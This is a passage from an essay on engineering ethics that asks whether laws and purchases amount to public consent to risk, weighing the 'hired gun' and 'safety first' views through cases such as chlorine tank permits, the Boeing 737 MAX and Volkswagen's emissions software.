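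The FAA sets numerical limits on the risk to the public. The expected number of casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch among everyone outside the operation, and no one person's chance of becoming a casualty may exceed one in a million. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If a private spacecraft were as dangerous as the shuttle, its passengers could legally accept a risk about 15,000 times greater than the limit for a bystander. Congress and the FAA have thus created a double standard like the one Starr thought he had found in people's behaviour.

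These rules are sensible, and they support the view that a signature can replace a safety standard only for the person who signs. They also avoid the worst feature of OceanGate's arrangement, because an operator cannot escape the duty to inform people by calling them something other than passengers. But passengers still depend on the operator to find out what might go wrong.

The limits for bystanders do not amount to consent, and they apply to each launch separately. Rockets now lift off from Florida about 100 times a year. If every launch exposed the same person to the maximum allowed risk, her yearly chance of death or serious injury would be about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the risk of death to a neighbour of the gas depot. Real launches usually expose people to less than the limit, but a resident would still need the yearly total to judge whether her risk was acceptable.

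### The right to know

On the night of 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, killing thousands of people. Many people living nearby did not know what the plant stored, or that breathing through a wet cloth would have given them some protection. The following August, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local emergency planners about the dangerous chemicals they hold. Many companies must also report each year how much they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes those figures in its Toxics Release Inventory.

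Like the ambient-risk rule, the law requires disclosure but doesn't let anyone refuse a plant, so at best it makes implicit consent better informed. It seems to have had some effect. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in 1989, the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. Reported releases then fell by nearly half over a decade, although part of the fall may reflect changes in how companies estimated their waste.

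Figures on routine pollution are little help in estimating the chance of another disaster like Bhopal. In 1990 Congress required plants with large amounts of certain chemicals to prepare risk management plans, which describe past accidents, safety measures and the worst possible release. Companies began filing these plans in 1999, and that same year Congress restricted access to the worst-case scenarios because it feared that terrorists would use them. People can read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, where they may take notes but not make copies.

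In 2024 the EPA put much of the other information from the plans online, where anyone could look up nearby plants. Industry groups objected that this was a security risk, and the agency took the tool down in April 2025. It had already announced that it would reconsider a 2024 rule that strengthened the programme, including what companies must tell their neighbours. Residents could still visit a reading room or file a records request, and volunteers had put copies of older data online. Security is a reasonable ground for withholding a map of worst cases, which the tool did not include, but a weaker one for withholding the name of a chemical from people who live beside the tank.

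Even a complete plan would not have told the chlorine tank's neighbours how often its relief valve sticks, which is what they most needed to know. The form asks whether a plant uses relief valves but not how reliable they are, so the plans for the cheap valve and the better one could look the same. A company also does not have to file its first plan until the chemical arrives on site, and by then the neighbours have lost their best chance to object. They may have only 30 days to comment when the plant's air pollution permit comes up for renewal. A federal agency has 20 working days to answer a records request and often takes longer, so a resident who asked for the plan on the first day might receive it after the comment period had closed.

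## If implicit consent counts, does safety first collapse into the hired-gun view?

Suppose that laws and purchases do express the public's consent, in spite of the gaps in what people know. The engineer choosing a relief valve for the chlorine tank could then reason like this:

1. An engineer may add to the public's risk if the public consents.
2. The public consents to whatever its laws allow and its members buy.
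3. So an engineer may work on any lawful product that sells.
4. So an engineer need only ask whether a project is lawful and whether somebody will pay for it.

This argument ends in the hired-gun view. That is awkward for people who put safety first, because many of them would accept the argument's first step. They want companies to publish risks so that people can agree to them or refuse. If buying and voting are ways of agreeing, an engineer with a lawful project and a paying client can already take the public to have consented.

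The argument has two gaps. First, it begins by using "the public" to mean everyone at risk, but most people who buy chlorine don't live beside the tank. Second, permission to do a job does not settle how to do it. A surgeon whose patient has agreed to an operation still has to wash her hands, and an engineer whose tank has a permit may still owe the neighbours a warning if she finds a crack in it.

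A defender can answer both objections. They can reply that the neighbours didn't buy anything but could vote, and that the law already lists what engineers owe people while they work, so an engineer who obeys it has met those duties too.

### If only explicit consent counted

The quickest way to avoid the collapse is to deny that buying and voting ever count as consent, but then almost nobody could build anything. Suppose a bakery wants a second delivery van, which will give each of the 30,000 people along its route a one-in-a-billion chance each year of being killed by it. The baker would need 30,000 signatures, and anyone who drove round to collect them would need signatures too, because that driving also puts people at risk.

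Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Besides setting a fixed limit below which risks need no consent, one solution is to let people impose risks if they pay for them. At $10 million a life, the baker would owe each resident one cent a year, or $300 in all, and mailing the payments would cost far more than that. Payment also doesn't help the person the van kills. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to solve the problem by arguing that people have a right not to have others expose them to risks of serious harm, but that those who impose risks also have rights, which a rule that stopped them from doing anything would violate.

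Refusing to count silence as consent leads to paralysis only if consent is the only thing that can justify a risk. The numbered argument relies on a weaker claim, that consent is enough to justify a risk, and someone can deny that buying and voting imply consent without thinking that consent is the only justification. The baker can probably still buy the van, because everybody on its route eats food that came in somebody's van, and that reason holds whether or not they agreed to the risk. The gas company can still build its depot too, but it has to give the neighbours a better reason than that they buy gas.

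### What people were told

Buyers and officials can consent only to risks they know about, and engineers often know more than they do. OceanGate's passengers, for example, signed a waiver without knowing the state of the hull. If implicit consent counts, someone therefore has to inform the people whose consent is assumed.

Someone who holds the hired-gun view can accept most of this. The law already forbids fraud and makes companies file reports, so an engineer who fills in every form truthfully has told the public what it asked to know. But officials write the forms before they know what will go wrong, and the form for the chlorine tank leaves out the valve's failure rate.

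A more generous defender would say that the engineer should also volunteer the failure rate. The regulator and the residents could then object, and if the permit were still granted, the argument from implicit consent would hold. We can call this engineer a candid hired gun. She makes sure that people at risk can find out what she knows, stops work if the client forbids her to disclose it, and otherwise does any lawful job the client wants. The ambient-risk rule requires nothing more of her.

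The concession is larger than it sounds, because a hired gun owes the public only what any citizen owes, and most of us don't expect citizens to break a client's confidence to warn strangers. Engineering managers would not have liked it either. Broome told his class that he doubted any engineer alive in 1986 believed engineering was free of risk. He said engineers disagreed about whether to tell everybody, and that senior managers were very hostile to Martin and Schinzinger's idea of engineering as an experiment on the public because they opposed letting people know.

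### People who bought nothing

The market argument does not apply to the neighbours of a chlorine tank, so the case for building the tank depends on the permit. The best defence of a permit is that a fair procedure can bind people who did not agree to the result.

That defence may well be right, but it changes the argument's first step. The original step was that an engineer may add risk if the public consents, which both sides could accept. The new one is that she may add any risk the public's representatives have allowed. Someone who holds the safety-first view has no reason to grant that, because it is very nearly the argument's conclusion.

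Also, some people who use a product cannot vote in the country that regulates it. A passenger on an Indonesian airline may fly in an aeroplane that American officials certified under American law, but she cannot vote for the legislators who supervise those officials. Her own government can inspect the plane again, but in practice most countries rely heavily on the certificate from the country that built it.

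### When the law is behind

In the textbook *Ethics and Engineering*, Behnam Taebi argues that law tends to lag behind technology and that engineers are, in principle, the first to know when a rule has become inadequate. He uses the Pinto as an example.

A defender can reply that an engineer who notices a gap should tell the legislature about it rather than fill it with her own opinion. This is a good reply when there is time. In a 1996 case, the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer testing software for plants that affect public safety. The software passed under existing standards, but the engineer knew that a stricter draft was about to appear and that the software might fail it. More tests would take at least six months and cost the company a lot of money. The board, as NSPE recalled in a later opinion on driverless cars, told the engineer to make a recommendation on technical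 grounds alone, so that the company could make an informed decision. Because the decision stayed with the company, the people living near the plants would have had to rely on its conscience during those months.

Sometimes the law is lax because legislators weakened it. Workers can die in seconds when an unsupported trench collapses, and between 100 and 300 people a year have died this way in the United States, according to the Online Ethics Center (2021). Soil may stand for months or collapse at once, and a sample taken a few feet away may not show how it will behave. A trench box, a frame that holds the sides apart, protects the workers. *Trench Boxes and the Construction Site*, a teaching case, reports that 18 people died in Texas trench collapses in 1987 before the state passed a safety law that September, and that two died in 1988. In January 1990 Texas relaxed the law so that an engineer's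 plans only had to cite the federal regulation, leaving the contractor to work out how to support the trench.

One year's deaths are weak evidence about a law, since the amount of building work varies. But an engineer in Texas after 1990 could not say that the legislature had overlooked trenches, because it had considered them twice. If she designs the support anyway, she does more than Texas requires, and the client pays for it. Someone who holds the hired-gun view would say that this is now the contractor's job. Either choice may be reasonable if the contractor is competent, since federal rules still require protection in most trenches more than five feet deep. The two views conflict when she has seen this contractor skip the trench box before, because she knows that a worker may die even though the law makes the trench the contractor's responsibility.

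### Who writes the standards

Much of the law on dangerous machines began as engineers' opinion. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. *On Robots Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023) recounts that companies had claimed steam machinery was too complex for hurried regulation, and that the danger came under control only after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) demanded risk analysis and transparency. ASME published its first boiler code ten years after the explosion. Most American states have since written it into law, and it covers the kind of relief valve used on a chlorine tank.

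An engineer on the committee that drafts such a code can't learn from the law how reliable a valve should be, because the law will require whatever the committee decides. She could vote for whatever suits her employer, and some members surely do. But the legislature adopted the code on the understanding that the committee was trying to keep people safe. If its members were all hired guns, "lawful" would mean little more than "acceptable to manufacturers", and there would be little basis for claiming that the public had consented.

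A defender could answer that engineers owe the public this judgement when they write standards but may set it aside when they design. That position is consistent, and judges and legislators divide their roles in a similar way, but it works less well in engineering because applying a standard also takes judgement. Aviation rules, for instance, require more protection against failures with worse effects, and the manufacturer's engineers largely decide how bad those effects would be. A design that would otherwise be illegal complies if they classify a failure as minor.

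### Leaving the decision to democracy

Florman and many others would say that the argument is sound and its conclusion welcome, because people who answer to voters should decide how much danger a town accepts. But this doesn't give engineers a reason to take every lawful job, because permission is different from an order. A legislature that allows casinos does not oblige anyone to deal cards, and an engineer who turns down work on a lawful tank has not overruled the legislature, since the company can hire someone else.

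This is harder to say if every engineer refuses, because then the tank does not get built and a profession has blocked what voters allowed. That is a real drawback. But if the profession refuses openly and gives its reasons, legislators can respond. They can change the licensing rules, order the work, or decide that the engineers' objections have merit.

Voters also don't always choose what defenders of the hired-gun view expect. American law requires employers to cut workers' exposure to toxic substances as far as is feasible, even where the cost exceeds the measured benefit. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, the law professor Gregory Keating defends such rules against economists who call them irrational, arguing that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because harm does special damage to people's ability to run their own lives. An engineer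 who leaves everything to democracy will therefore follow something close to safety first in a dye works and something much looser beside a chlorine tank. That difference may only reflect which hazards had caused a disaster or prompted trade union pressure, rather than what voters want.

In an essay reprinted in PDH Academy's course for licensed engineers, Patrick Little, Darin Barney and Richard Hink argue that engineers cannot leave the public's welfare to others in this way. They regard engineering as a form of political judgement. An engineer who judges a client's figures good enough to show a planning board is already deciding what the public will be able to decide.

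### Safety, or only honesty?

These replies do not save everything that the paramountcy clause seems to promise. They establish most firmly that an engineer must not let people take a risk they don't know about. A candid hired gun agrees, so we have to ask whether she and an engineer who puts safety first ever disagree.

The safety-first and hired-gun views both allow an engineer to design a motorcycle whose buyers know the dangers. On Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition, those buyers are not members of the public with respect to that risk, so designing the motorcycle is consistent with putting public safety first.

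The two views may disagree when a cheap fix is available. *The Right to an Unsafe Car?*, by the philosopher Eugene Schlossberger (2013), asks whether Ford could have announced the Pinto's defect and sold an $11 shield for the tank as an optional extra. A candid hired gun would accept that, but Schlossberger would have fitted the shield to every car. He distinguishes mere choices, such as chocolate over vanilla, from proclamative choices, which declare what a person stands for, such as refusing to betray one's country. A third kind, high-impact choices, greatly affects whether someone can go on making proclamative ones. Losing the chance to save $11 takes away only a mere choice, whereas burning to death ends a person's proclamative choices altogether.

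To show how little mere choice is worth, Schlossberger imagines Willy the Willer, a creature with free will whose only decision is whether to press a red button connected to nothing. If we urgently needed the button for a moment and could borrow it without Willy noticing or minding, it is hard to believe we would wrong him much. Schlossberger thinks Willy lacks most of what makes a person's choices important, because Willy has no values to express.

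This is convincing for the $11 shield but less so for the more expensive features he lists, such as lane-departure warnings at $1,000 to $2,000. A buyer who cannot afford the safer car may keep her old one, which is probably more dangerous than a new car with or without the feature. Schlossberger also accepts that consumer choice should sometimes win, and he notes that nobody objects to the sale of mountaineering gear. His second reason for fitting the shield is that carmakers have little incentive to explain in advertisements that a fuel tank may burn, so few buyers would have made an informed choice. He wants engineers to counteract this. His second reason would not apply if buyers understood the risk.

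The two views seriously disagree about cases where people know about a grave but lawful risk and can do nothing about it. Suppose the chlorine company publishes the failure rates of both valves, the residents object, and the board permits the cheaper one anyway. The candid hired gun would install it, but the safety-first engineer would refuse, because publishing the failure rates doesn't make a 2 per cent chance of killing five people any less bad for the residents.

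Road engineers face a milder version every week. Schultheiss writes that engineers in the built environment routinely seal designs knowing that people will die when drivers make predictable mistakes. He first describes a motorist killed while turning left across three lanes of traffic moving at 45 miles an hour. Investigators often blame the driver for failing to yield, though a traffic signal could have prevented the crash. The drawings are public, the road meets the standard and the voters elected the council, which could count as implicit consent. If a signal costs $400,000 and would save one life over thirty years, even an engineer who gives safety no special weight should ask for it, whereas a candid hired gun would mention it and draw the road without it.

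An engineer's duty to disclose risks is a duty of safety, not a separate duty of honesty that survives the collapse argument on its own. She has no duty to publish her client's prices or its plans for next year, but she has to publish the failure rate of a valve because people need it to protect themselves. Disclosure protects people when they can act on what they learn. The Challenger astronauts could have refused to fly, whereas the residents who lose at the hearing can only move house. If disclosure leaves people as exposed as they were, the reason for requiring it is also a reason for the engineer to protect them in some other way, most obviously by refusing to exceed a limit on risk.

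### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX was a lawful product, and by early 2019 airlines had ordered about 5,000.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down again. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and did it again seconds after the pilots corrected it. Both crashes began this way. A Lion Air flight fell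 into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together they killed 346 people.

Boeing had a strong motive to say little about the software, MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing meanwhile made the software about four times as powerful. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided what pilots had to learn. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors tried.

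The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month staff investigation, reports that Boeing also withheld a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond in about four seconds. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes, but Boeing's own admissions support its main finding about concealment.

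The officials who set the training requirements, the airlines, the pilots and the passengers could have refused the risk of Boeing's 737 MAX, but none of them knew what it was. They therefore had not consented to it, even if people normally consent to risk through the law and through what they buy. A defender of the hired-gun view can add that deceiving the FAA was illegal, so the MAX was never acceptable on that view.

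That is correct, but it was much easier to see in 2021 than in 2015. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The software went into service relying on one sensor. The plane was still being certified when the engineer wrote, and if the engineers had believed that certification would settle the matter, they would have had no reason to press the question.

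The certificate was also partly Boeing's own work, because the FAA allowed Boeing employees to perform certification tasks on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this arrangement as conflicted. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. An engineer in that position who asks what the law requires is relying partly on her own judgment.

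More candour would not have prevented every mistake. The committee called the crashes the "horrific culmination" of faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secretive management and weak regulation. An engineer who believed that any crew would react in four seconds would have passed her mistake on to the FAA in good faith. Using both sensors would have helped even if her belief was wrong, and Boeing made that change before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

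The weeks after the first crash are a harder case for anyone who would leave the decision to officials. By then the FAA knew about MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Passengers learned of the estimate a year later. The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly 650,000 flights, so a passenger's chance of dying on each flight was about 1 in 325,000, or about the risk of driving 250 miles on American roads. Many people would accept that risk for a journey they cared about, but far fewer would if another airline offered the same journey at the same price in a much safer plane.

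The courts did not settle who had done wrong. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing because the Justice Department asked him to, although he disagreed with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). In August 2026 Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died in the Ethiopian crash, heard Boeing admit full responsibility for it in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

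### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars had the software.

This was wrong on every view of engineers' duties, since the device was illegal and existed only to deceive a regulator. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, blamed a few rogue engineers. When Congress asked him whether he had known, he answered, "Personally, no. I am not an engineer." Taebi quotes a former head of the American road safety agency, who doubted that a few engineers could have done it alone, given the teams and reviews involved in designing a car. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that some engineers had objected in 2006,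 and that a manager had decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Those who obeyed were loyal to their employer, but even on the hired-gun view, engineers must work within the law.

The case is more useful as an example of consent by purchase. The software hid the cars' pollution from buyers as well as regulators, but a buyer who knew the truth might have bought one anyway. She got good mileage and lively acceleration, and other people breathed most of the exhaust. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the 482,000 affected cars sold in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths (plausible range 10 to 150), or about one for every 8,000 cars. If cleaner exhaust treatment had cost $350 a car, preventing each death would have cost about $2.8 million, well below the $10 million at which regulators value preventing one. No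 buyer had a reason to pay the $350, because she would have received almost none of the benefit.

Volkswagen's repair is a better test of the hired-gun view than the original fraud. The company installed new software in its European cars with the German regulator's approval. Recirculating exhaust gas lowers nitrogen oxide emissions, but the new software reduced recirculation outside a range of about 15 to 33°C. Carmakers said that this protected the engine. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. In July 2022 the European Union's highest court ruled that the new software was also a defeat device, and that protecting the engine could not excuse one that operated for most of the year. Until then, an engineer working on the repair could have pointed to her employer's order, the regulator's approval and millions of paying customers, while knowing that the cars emitted more nitrogen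 oxides in cold weather.

The table gives the verdicts that the three kinds of engineer would probably reach.

| Case | Hired gun | Candid hired gun | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle whose buyers know the dangers | Designs it | Designs it | Designs it |
| Cheaper chlorine valve, failure rate secret | Fits it | Stops work | Refuses |
| Cheaper chlorine valve, failure rate published, permit granted | Fits it | Fits it | Refuses |
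| Texas trench after 1990, careless contractor | Leaves it to the contractor | Warns the workers | Designs the support |
| MCAS with one sensor | Continues, unless she knows of the deception | Makes sure the FAA, pilots and passengers can find out | Insists on two sensors |
| Volkswagen's test-detecting software | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Volkswagen's approved repair, before 2022 | Installs it | Publishes the cold-weather emissions, then installs it | Refuses, unless the engine would otherwise fail dangerously |
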